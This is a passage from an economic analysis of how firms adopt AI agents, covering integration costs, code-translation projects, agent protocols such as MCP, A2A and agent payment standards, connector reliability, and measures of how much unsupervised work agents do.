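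Much of the disagreement about success rates comes from definitions. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). That article is a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story. About 100 firms completed the full survey.

| What counts as success | Share | Out of |
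|---|---|---|
| The firm has deployed agents | 80% | UK financial firms surveyed |
| The firm gives agents high autonomy | 2% | UK financial firms surveyed |
| AI has raised productivity | About 50% | UK businesses using AI |
| AI has cut costs | 24% | UK businesses using AI |
| The pilot has measurably affected profit and loss | About 5% | Generative AI pilots in Project NANDA |

An agent that reads real invoices while a clerk approves every entry would count as a success in the top row but might fail in all the others. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a study of 12 companies, counts an agent as deployed only when it is part of an active software development workflow. In four of the companies, experimental agents were clearly ahead of anything in production. A survey question about whether those companies "had" such agents would not have distinguished experiments from production use.

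Costa argues that the main barrier is deployment, not model quality, but Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work suggest otherwise for some tasks. In an ordinary firm, it is hard to tell which of the two is causing an agent's mistakes. A participant in *Agentic AI in Industry* thought it unfair to compare agents with developers, because the agents did not have all the information. An invoice agent without access to the delivery records will make mistakes that look like poor judgement. The manufacturer could test this by manually giving the agent every relevant record for 100 past invoices. If it still makes the same mistakes, better connections will not help.

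### Agents that do the integration work

Agents can do part of the integration work themselves. An agent can read the code of an old accounting package, document what each part does, write the connector and suggest which supplier records are duplicates. If the code is in a programming language that few people still know, agents may be able to translate the code into a modern one.

The best-documented translation is of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

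Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Soon after the full run began, the agents started undoing one another's work, so he had to change their instructions. Later, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. Two reviewers, also copies of Claude, had instructions to find reasons each change was wrong. They caught errors in code that compiled and looked plausible.

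Writing the code took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it compiled at first. Agents fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours, then worked on getting the program to run and pass its tests. Willison (2026) puts the computing cost at about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per original line. Sumner didn't have to pay this because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and hardly anyone noticed the change.

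GitHub's project was larger and more gradual. The company rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub continued to release new versions. Headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) compares that account with what the project involved. The $120,000 is at most 15 cents per line of Rust and excludes the salaries of the people who reviewed the code.

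Neither project would probably have happened without agents. Sumner had ruled out spending a year on a rewrite and planned to keep repairing the Zig version. GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), likewise describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. Cheaper integration may therefore lead firms to start more projects and spend more on integration in total, even as each project costs less.

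Hospitals and banks should not expect the same results. Bun's tests contain a million assertions, each checking a detail of the program's behaviour. The tests are written in a language that works with both the old version and the new. A hospital's billing system may have no such tests, and the people who wrote it may have retired. Agents could record what the old system does with thousands of real bills and check that the new one does the same. But those records would miss rare events, such as a change in tax rules, and the new system would reproduce the old one's mistakes.

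A program translated into another programming language is easier to judge when public benchmarks test similar work. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) had a language model translate Codex CLI, a coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and used public benchmarks to guide improvements. Those benchmarks suit a coding agent because they consist of coding tasks, but no public benchmark covers one bank's rules for closing a dead customer's account.

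Expert teams also have more authority over their software. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun and could decide to merge the result, but a bank often depends on code a supplier owns. 凤凰网 reports that in the Bank of England's survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety.

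Even excellent coding agents would not speed up the slower parts of many deployments. The next table uses invented times for the manufacturer's invoice project and assumes that the steps happen one after another.

| Work | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors and data cleaning | 10 weeks | 1 week |
| Testing | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Approvals, new procedure and training | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
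| Total | 26 weeks | 15 weeks |

Agents cut the time spent on technical work by almost 80%, but the total time by only 42%. Approvals, procedure and training now take up 80% of the time, compared with 46% before. Further progress in coding could save the manufacturer at most three more weeks, while a faster approval process could save far more. Common connection standards, covered in "Software interfaces and payment systems built for agents", would mainly reduce the time in the first row.

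### Indicators of integration cost

*Median weeks from contract to routine use* is the most direct measure. "Routine use" needs a fixed definition, for example that the agent has handled at least half of the eligible tasks for four weeks in a row. No public series seems to exist. Suppliers could publish one, since they have the contract dates and usage records. The UK government could also add the question to its research, which already covers timescales. The median would also fall if experienced firms bought second and third agents, or if buyers chose easier tasks, so first deployments need a separate figure.

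Leaving out unfinished projects can also make the median completion time too short. If 100 firms sign contracts in January and 30 finish in ten weeks, the median among completed projects in April is ten weeks, even if the other 70 take a year. A better report would follow every firm that signed in the same quarter and give the share using agents routinely after 13, 26 and 52 weeks.

*Services spending per dollar of software* compares what firms pay consultants and integrators with what they pay for the agent. Costa cites research by Menlo Ventures, an investor in AI companies, which found that integration and maintenance dominate the cost of enterprise AI. Large IT services companies could publish the ratio for their own projects, and statistical agencies that already survey AI spending could ask for the two amounts separately. The ratio can rise even when integration costs stay the same.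 If a firm pays $100,000 for software and $200,000 for services, halving the software price doubles the ratio from 2 to 4. The ratio also falls when firms move integration work to their own staff. Measuring services spending per completed deployment, including the cost of the firm's own labour, would avoid both problems.

Surveys already measure versions of the *share of pilots that reach production*. Project NANDA has measured effects on profit, and S&P Global has asked more than 1,000 firms about abandoned AI projects. Regulators could collect more consistent figures. The Bank of England surveys AI use in the financial sector every two years, according to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). That survey could support a stable definition, but it is too infrequent for early warning. The share can also fall even as more pilots succeed. If pilots become cheap, firms may go from 100 pilots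 with 20 successes to 400 pilots with 40. The success rate halves while the number of working agents doubles, so reports should give that number alongside the percentage.

*Fixed-price integration offers* could give an earlier signal. A supplier who offers to connect an invoice agent to a common accounting package for a fixed sum is confident of the cost, whereas one who charges by the day leaves the customer with the risk of delay. Researchers could collect such offers from suppliers' price lists and public procurement records, noting what the price includes and who pays if the project fails. Low prices could also result from competition or from a supplier's wish to sell more computing, much as Detroit Edison once installed motors for free. A subsidised offer still lowers the customer's cost, but it may disappear when the supplier needs to make a profit.

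*Hiring of deployment engineers*, the staff whom AI suppliers send to help customers set up agents, is visible in job advertisements, which job sites and labour-market data companies could count every week. More hiring suggests that suppliers expect more deployments, but it may also mean that each deployment still needs much skilled labour. Distinguishing the two would require suppliers to report completed deployments per engineer. If that number rises while hiring stays flat, integration is getting cheaper, although a count of advertisements would show no change. Companies also rename existing jobs when a title becomes fashionable, so researchers should classify advertisements by the duties they describe.

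Shorter integration times can make adoption jump even if firms sign contracts no faster. Suppose firms sign ten contracts a week and every deployment takes 40 weeks, so ten agents enter routine use each week. Over the next year, firms keep signing at the same rate, but the time needed for a new deployment falls steadily from 40 weeks to 8. A firm that signs at the start of the year finishes in week 40, and one that signs at the end finishes in week 60. The year's 520 contracts therefore reach routine use within 20 weeks, at a rate of 26 a week.

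The median time among completed deployments would not show this in advance, because it would stay at 40 weeks until the surge begins in week 40. An observer would have to track earlier indicators, such as the time from contract to the first real invoice the agent reads, or the delivery dates that suppliers will guarantee to new customers.

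## Software interfaces and payment systems built for agents

People use business software through screens. An API (application programming interface) lets one program operate another without a screen, but a programmer usually has to read its manual and write code for it first. An agent-ready interface also gives the agent a description of what the service can do and what the agent is allowed to do there. For example, an agent ordering printer paper for an office needs six things from the shop.

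| What the agent needs | Example |
|---|---|
| A description of the functions | "Search products" and "place order", each with an explanation the model can read |
| A way to call them | A web address and an agreed message format |
| Delegated permission | The office manager lets the agent use the firm's account without giving it her password |
| Limits | Paper and ink only, up to $200 a month |
| A record of actions | A log of what the agent ordered, and for whom |
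| Proof of the buyer's consent | Evidence that the shop and the bank can check if the manager disputes the order |

Several common standards now cover parts of this list.

### One request over the Model Context Protocol

The most widely used standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now governs it. A service that supports MCP runs a server, often called a connector, which lists the available tools and carries out the agent's calls.

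In October 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis announced a connector for FRED, its free database of economic statistics, in *Connect your AI assistant to FRED* (2026). FRED now includes 14 series from Ramp, a corporate card company, on business spending on AI, according to St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Suppose a user asks an assistant how the share of businesses paying for AI has changed since January. The sign-in and tools described below come from the instructions in St. Louis Fed's *FRED MCP Connector*.

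1. The user adds FRED from the assistant's directory or pastes in the connector's address. FRED opens a sign-in page, where the user creates a free account and authorises that assistant. A second assistant would need its own authorisation.
2. The assistant's software requests the list of tools. FRED has five: search for a series, read its description, fetch its values, create a download link and draw a graph.
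3. The model picks the search tool and supplies keywords. The software sends a message containing the tool's name, the keywords and the version of MCP in use.
4. FRED returns the matching series. The model reads the description of the likeliest one to check that it measures a percentage of firms.
5. The model fetches the values since January and writes the answer.

None of the five tools can change FRED's data, so the worst likely result is a wrong answer. A tool that changes records needs more safeguards. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a server receives a call to delete three files and returns a request for confirmation. The assistant's software shows the request to the user, then resends the original call with the user's answer.

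Much of the remaining work also involves permissions. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in its July 2026 release announcement that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. The standard leaves a lot up to the developers of the applications that connect to these servers. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) studied 1,723 such applications in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* and noted that developers have no conventions to follow for human oversight.

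### What a shared standard saves

Without a standard, connecting each of m agents to each of n services takes m × n custom links. With a standard, each agent and each service needs a single adapter, so the total is m + n.

| Agents | Services | Custom links | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 210 |
| 11 | 200 | 2,200 | 211 |

The first row describes a firm that connects one agent to its own five systems. A standard saves the firm no work unless someone else has already written the adapters. In the last row, adding an eleventh agent takes one adapter instead of 200 links. These figures are upper limits, since few agents need every service.

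Supporting several competing standards takes more adapters than supporting one, but still far fewer than building a separate link between every agent and every service. If ten agents and 200 services all supported three standards, they would need 630 adapters instead of 2,000 links. Each service would maintain three adapters instead of ten links. However, a common format only makes the connection possible. Someone still has to decide what the agent may do and clean the data it will find.

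### Agents that deal with other agents

MCP connects an agent to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects it to another agent, which may belong to a different company. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an exchange works. For example, a manufacturer's invoice agent might find a bill for goods that never arrived. It reads a file called an "agent card", which lists the skills of the supplier's agent and how to sign in. It then sends a message, and the supplier's agent opens a task that both sides can track. The task can pause while the supplier's agent waits for more information, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The manufacturer sees the answer but not the supplier's data or its agent's reasoning.

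Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. In August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, and by November its stable version was 1.0.1. The project's own announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), reports that more than 150 organisations back it. Backing a protocol takes little effort, and Rijo's article reports that only five of 22 AI firms use A2A.

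Eon, a cloud data company, found two gaps when it used A2A in its own products. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer. These gaps correspond to delegated permission and a record of actions in the paper example. Eon would still choose A2A. The Linux Foundation has since taken on the Agent Name Service, a standard for verifying agents' identities, but Eon needed to identify the person behind the agent.

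### Paying for things

The main payment and shopping protocols all appeared between May 2025 and January 2026.

| Protocol | What it adds | Who started or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Checkout inside an assistant, with a payment token limited to one seller and a maximum amount | OpenAI and Stripe |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed proof of what the buyer authorised | Google, which contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for sign-in, in 2026 |
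| Universal Commerce Protocol | A common format for finding products, ordering and after-sales service | Google and Shopify, with other retailers |
| x402 | Small automatic payments in digital currency, for example for data | Coinbase, then a foundation within the Linux Foundation |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Signatures that let shops tell approved agents from other bots | Visa |

AP2 shows how proof of consent can work. In the version Google first published, a buyer who is present approves the exact basket and signs it digitally. A buyer who will be absent signs an instruction in advance, such as "two boxes of paper, under $40, by Friday". If the agent orders ten boxes, the shop and the bank can compare the order with the signed instruction. The protocol does not by itself settle who pays for the mistake.

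Payment standards were still unsettled in late 2026. EMVCo, which sets the card industry's chip-card standards, was developing a way to share what a consumer had authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported that Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others were working on another standard, for personal agents that deal with businesses. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) describes one of the efforts to make existing protocols work together. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one.

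That advice is sensible for a large retailer, which can afford several adapters. A small shop will probably wait until its e-commerce platform adds them. The decisions of a few platforms, such as Shopify, may therefore matter more than those of thousands of merchants.

Announcements have been a poor guide to how many merchants go live. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow the first Etsy sellers. Few had gone live by March 2026, when OpenAI shifted its focus to checkout on merchants' own sites and apps. Transaction counts can mislead too. That same month, the analytics firm Artemis estimated that x402 carried only about $28,000 of payments a day and that roughly half of the transactions were artificial. Both figures are nine months old, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a current measure.

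### How many connectors work

The official MCP registry, a public list of connectors, grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026). *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 49,562 records on 24 October. If the two counts are comparable, the registry tripled in just over three months.

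Many of those connectors do not work. Afsar randomly selected 400 of the connectors that users install on their own computers and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. Of these, 195 (48.8%) started properly, 53 needed credentials, and 150 failed to start, though some of the failures may have been temporary. In a hand-picked set of well-known connectors, 16 of 24 started, so studies that begin with popular connectors overstate how much of the registry works.

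Connectors that run on the supplier's own servers do better. Wang and colleagues tested the same 1,000 in October and November, again without signing in.

| Result | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Responded, old version of MCP only | 499 | 400 |
| Responded, July 2026 version (alone or with an old one) | 127 | 149 |
| Required a login | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

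A connector that requires a login may work well, and business software usually requires one. The rise in unreachable connectors partly reflects a fault that day on a single host, which held 47 of the 119. Support for the July version is a rough measure of maintenance. Of the connectors whose version was visible, 73% still offered only an old one four months after the release. Their owners may be in no hurry to update, because the old versions still work and MCP has set no date for retiring them.

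Of the 422 connectors that offered only an old version in the October test and still responded in the November test, 27 had added the new version. Sixteen of those 27 shared a domain, so a single company's update can look like an industry-wide trend.

A working connector can also change after a firm has approved it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, 40.6% had done so silently, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. A careful firm would have to review such connectors repeatedly, which adds to the recurring cost of integration.

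### Downloads, use and permission to act

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of software development kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. MCP's own figure is close to half a billion. Developers use these kits to build connectors and the applications that use them, but automated systems may download the same kit every time they test a program. The figures show that developers are active, but they don't measure how many tasks agents complete.

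*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the most detailed study of what connectors do, classified 177,436 public MCP tools. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This suggests a rapid move from reading to acting, though 90% of server downloads were for software development and other IT work, where an "action" is often an edit to a programmer's own files. Stein also had to assume that everyone who downloaded a server used all its tools equally.

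Servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. But public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers only roughly kept pace. Agents have also made servers easier to build. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. A server that takes an afternoon to write is weak evidence that anybody wants it.

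Connectors that can change records are hard to count. MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's random sample had no such labels, so a researcher would have to read each tool's description or test it. A cautious firm would face the same work and may block unlabelled tools instead.

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, told the Model Context Protocol project that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month. Its customers are engineers, so the share is probably much lower for accounting or payroll software. Queries also only read data. But a percentage of all activity on a service is far more informative about actual use than a download count, and most large software companies could calculate it.

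### Sites that keep agents out

Some companies are making access harder. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites and testing a system that charges crawlers per page. Crawlers mostly collect text, so blocking them is less of an obstacle to an agent that books a hotel for one customer, but a website's filters may not distinguish between the two. Since February 2026, eBay's terms have gone further by banning agents that place orders without human review.

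Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 because the agent in Perplexity's browser shopped on Amazon for users who had signed in. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same rights as the customer it works for. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court then paused the order. If Amazon's view prevails, an agent will need permission from both the customer and the website, and a large website could refuse every agent except its own.

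Fees are a milder obstacle. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase reached agreements to charge the main companies that collect bank data for customers' finance apps. Software suppliers could charge for agents' access in a similar way. The invented claims firm in "Why adoption can jump after years of slow growth" would gain $5 from each task, so an access fee of $1 per task would remove a fifth of its gain.

A ban can also be a sign of adoption, since a shop has little reason to forbid agents that never visit. But a shop that blocks unknown agents is preparing for agents only if it also offers an approved route, such as accepting those with Visa's signature. A useful survey would test the largest websites every quarter and record whether each one blocks unknown agents and whether it offers an approved route.

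### Agents that use ordinary screens

The main weakness of interfaces built for agents as an indicator is that an agent can also use software as a person does, by looking at an image of the screen, moving the pointer and typing. If that works well enough, firms could adopt agents rapidly while every count of such interfaces stays flat.

Agents have kept getting better at operating software through the screen. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% in March 2026, compared with 72.4% for people in the original study, and newer models have come out since. But matching people on a benchmark is not enough for unattended payroll, where a firm cannot accept one failure in four. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If a task takes 30 clicks and each is 99% reliable, the agent completes it without a mistake only 74% of the time, or 97% if each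 click is 99.9% reliable. Agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the real figures should be better. A single call to a good software interface might replace all 30 clicks.

Operating software through a screen also costs more. Under the formula Anthropic published for earlier Claude models, an image of 1,024 by 768 pixels uses about 1,050 tokens. An agent that takes 30 images and rereads all the earlier ones at each step processes about 490,000 tokens, which costs almost $1.50 at an illustrative $3 per million tokens. A call that uses 2,000 tokens costs less than a cent. The $1.50 is close to a worst case, because developers can reduce it a lot by discarding old images or storing the model's earlier work.

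The higher running cost may still be worth paying. If the claims firm's agent could operate the old system through the screen, set-up would cost $60,000 instead of $200,000, and running costs would rise from $1 to $2 a task.

| Method | Share of tasks with undetected errors | Yearly gain | Required gain | Does the firm adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom connector | 2% | $50,000 | $100,000 | No |
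| Screen use | 2% | $40,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Screen use, more errors | 2.5% | $25,000 | $30,000 | No |

Screen use makes adoption worthwhile for this firm, but an increase in undetected errors of half a percentage point reverses the result.

Developers already seem to be moving in this direction in Stein's data. General-purpose tools, which include those for operating a browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and computer-use tools drove much of the recent growth in actions. Playwright, one of the popular browser tools, is also a standard way to test websites, so some of those downloads were not meant to replace a missing interface. The data also cover screen control only when developers have packaged it as an MCP tool, so agents with screen control built in would not appear.

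Screen use is most promising inside a firm, on old software the firm controls. On other companies' websites, it runs into bans and filters that an approved interface avoids. Screen use also gives the agent all the access the employee's account has, and an employee who can enter invoices can often change bank details too. Banks and hospitals may therefore insist on proper interfaces even after agents can use screens perfectly, while smaller firms may let agents use screens instead.

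### The measurements that matter most

Public connectors can give some warning of what large AI companies will release. A volunteer published an unofficial connector for Google Calendar in December 2024. Stein notes that Anthropic added its own in April 2025 and OpenAI in August, four and eight months later. This one example was chosen because the big companies did follow, and it measures the time until a product existed, not until people used it routinely. Four measurements would indicate routine use better than the size of the registry.

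The most valuable indicator is probably the share of major business software products that give agents write access by default. Researchers could list the 100 most widely used products for accounting, payroll, customer records and similar work. Every quarter they would open an ordinary customer account for each and test whether an agent can read records, change them, delete them or spend money, and whether an administrator has to turn this on first. The default matters because a supplier can change it for every customer in one update, while each firm has to complete a security review before turning on an optional feature. Some customers will turn the access off, so suppliers should also report how many leave it on.

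Agents' share of changes to records is a close second. Honeycomb's figure for queries shows that a supplier can measure something similar. If agents made 1% of changes in an accounting package in January and 4% in July, their share would be doubling every three months, and a government could use that doubling time directly to calculate how early it has to act. Suppliers would need to keep a separate count of the agents' changes that a person approved one by one.

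The best payment figures would be the number of merchants with at least one completed agent purchase a month, and the value of those purchases after removing refunds, tests and transfers between related accounts. Card networks could report both if agents identified themselves when paying. The share of agent purchases that customers dispute would show whether proof of consent is working.

The fourth measurement is the share of work that agents complete through screens rather than special interfaces. Developers of the leading agents could calculate this each quarter from their own records, using the same types of task each time. If the share grows, a slow rise in write access would no longer be good evidence of slow adoption.

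## How much agents are allowed to do without supervision

An agent with write access can change a firm's records, but the firm can still require an employee to approve every change. Unattended work is work that an agent starts or continues without a person directing or approving each step. The amount of unattended work a firm allows limits how deeply it can adopt agents, because it has only so many employees to approve what agents do.

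### Why checking can cancel the saving

Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a report on a supplier. Instructing an agent takes her 5 minutes and checking its report takes 20. A good report saves her 35 minutes. If the report is bad, she writes her own and has lost 25. If p is the agent's chance of success, her average saving in minutes is

60p − 25,

so she gains if the agent succeeds more than 42% of the time. If she has to trace every figure to its source, checking might take 45 minutes, and the saving falls to 60p − 50. The agent then has to succeed 83% of the time for her to break even, and even a perfect agent saves her only 10 minutes.

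She would benefit from an agent that links each figure to its source, or from good evidence that she can safely check only one report in ten, but not from a faster agent.

The need to check agents' work already limits how much they produce at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour their human colleagues worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week, and would take the whole week if that output doubled.

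*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in the company's Claude sessions. Eliminating that waiting would therefore save four times as much time as making the agent infinitely fast. Some of the waiting probably happened while employees were at lunch or busy with something else, so the figure overstates how long checking takes.

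Glean's *Work AI Index* found that workers spend an average of 6.4 hours a week giving AI missing context, checking its output and correcting its mistakes. Glean sells workplace AI, so its survey may exaggerate problems that its products address. The survey also found that 69% of AI users admitted to delivering AI work that they had not reviewed, did not fully understand or could not defend. If that is even roughly right, some AI work is already unsupervised without employers realizing it.

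### How errors compound

Long tasks are harder to leave unattended because small error rates compound. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any error spoils the result, the chance of success is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

How much a firm lets an agent do unsupervised depends as much on the success rate the firm requires as on the agent's reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 690 steps, but for a 99% chance the task can be only about 10 steps long. By the same arithmetic, a model with a time horizon of 27 hours, which METR measures at 50% success, would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. This rough calculation helps explain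 why firms keep checking agents that do well in capability tests.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose an agent never fails on half of a firm's tasks and is 98% reliable per step on the other half. Its average reliability per step is still 99%. If every task has 50 steps, it completes all of the easy tasks and 36% of the hard ones, or 68% overall, compared with the 61% the formula predicts. If the firm can tell the two kinds apart in advance, it can let the agent do the easy tasks unsupervised and check its work on the hard ones.

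Recovery from errors can make a larger difference. An agent that is 99% reliable per step, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable. To recover, an agent needs a sign that something is wrong and a way to undo the error. A coding agent often has both, because failing tests reveal errors and it can restore the old code. An agent that pays the wrong supplier may have neither, and one that has misread a contract may check its work against the same misreading.

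The available evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that in conversations from November 2025, Claude succeeded less often as tasks became more complex. But complex tasks may also contain harder steps, which would produce the same pattern without compounding. In Axios's *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic economist Peter McCrory says human oversight is more valuable on the most complex tasks because Claude struggles most with them.

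Agents can also avoid errors by asking for help. Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to ask for approval. Each question ends an unattended run, so an agent with better judgement may sometimes have shorter runs.

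### Whether agents work at weekends

If agents worked around the clock, businesses' AI use would be spread more evenly across the week than their other activity, and the weekend share would be rising. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) tested this using records from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. Token use was steady from Monday to Friday and fell sharply at the weekend. Sunday's share of weekly tokens dropped from 9.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Ramp concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

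A simple model shows how much this rules out. A perfectly even load would put a seventh of the week's tokens, or 14.3%, on Sunday. Suppose that a share a of all tokens comes from agents that run evenly all week, and that h is Sunday's share of the remaining use. Then

Sunday's share = 14.3% × a + h × (1 − a).

Nobody has published h, so the table tries three values.

| Sunday's share of other use (h) | Always-on share, late 2025 | Always-on share, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in total tokens needed for always-on use to hold steady |
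|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 44% | 1.6 times |
| 3% | 60% | 29% | 2.1 times |
| 5% | 52% | 14% | 3.7 times |

In this model, always-on agents used at most 44% of tokens in the third quarter, and probably much less, since some people work on Sundays. The number of tokens these agents used may still have grown, because night and weekend use can rise even as faster growth in office use reduces its share. Even without the model, Sunday token use rose if total use grew by more than 56%, which it very likely did. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, increased more than fivefold between January and June.

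Agents may also work unattended without using any tokens on Sundays. An employee can start a six-hour run at five on a Tuesday afternoon and go home. Kharazian (2026) also published the Ramp letter, which he wrote with Stevens, in his newsletter, where a reader pointed out that customers send most of their requests on weekdays. An agent that answered all of them without help would still use most of its tokens between Monday and Friday. Hourly data would reveal that the Tuesday run was unattended, but not that the customer service agent was. To identify both, Ramp would need to know who started each run and who acted on the result.

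Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and the mix of AI users among them may have changed. If the heaviest users in 2025 were start-ups whose staff worked weekends, Sunday's share would fall as ordinary offices began using AI, regardless of what the agents were doing.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found a similar weekly pattern. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, in both its chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work. The work people brought to Claude at nights and weekends leaned towards better-paid occupations. That looks more like professionals working late than scheduled agents, and it makes an h of zero implausible. Ramp's finding is therefore good evidence that round-the-clock agents do not dominate business use, but weak evidence about unattended work on weekdays.

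### What AI companies' records show

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude use, separates automation, in which Claude completes a task with little input, from augmentation, in which the user works with it. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three quarters of companies using Claude delegated full tasks to it. Delegation has not increased rapidly in the index since then. Augmentation accounted for 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. Automation fell sharply among API customers over the same period.

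These categories are a poor measure of supervision. The index counts a conversation as automated if a user asks Claude to edit an email and then asks for a more casual version, even though the user directs each step. It also counts a request to translate a document as automated, whether or not anyone reads the translation.

The June report found that when people produced a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session had a single human prompt. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, and about two thirds of the average difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The gap remained when both products used the same model. A company that moves its staff from a chatbot to an agent could therefore rapidly increase unattended work without any improvement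 in the model.

Experience also changes how people supervise agents. In the February study, new users of Claude Code let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had partly replaced approving each action in advance with watching and stepping in.

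Among API customers, 73% of agents' actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where approving every step becomes impractical. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A 50-action task would therefore contain 0.4 irreversible actions on average, and a firm that approved only those would average fewer than one approval per task instead of 50. Some reversible actions also need approval, since a cancelled surgery can be rebooked but the patient may suffer in the meantime. The figures are approximate because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic cannot see reviews that customers carry out later.

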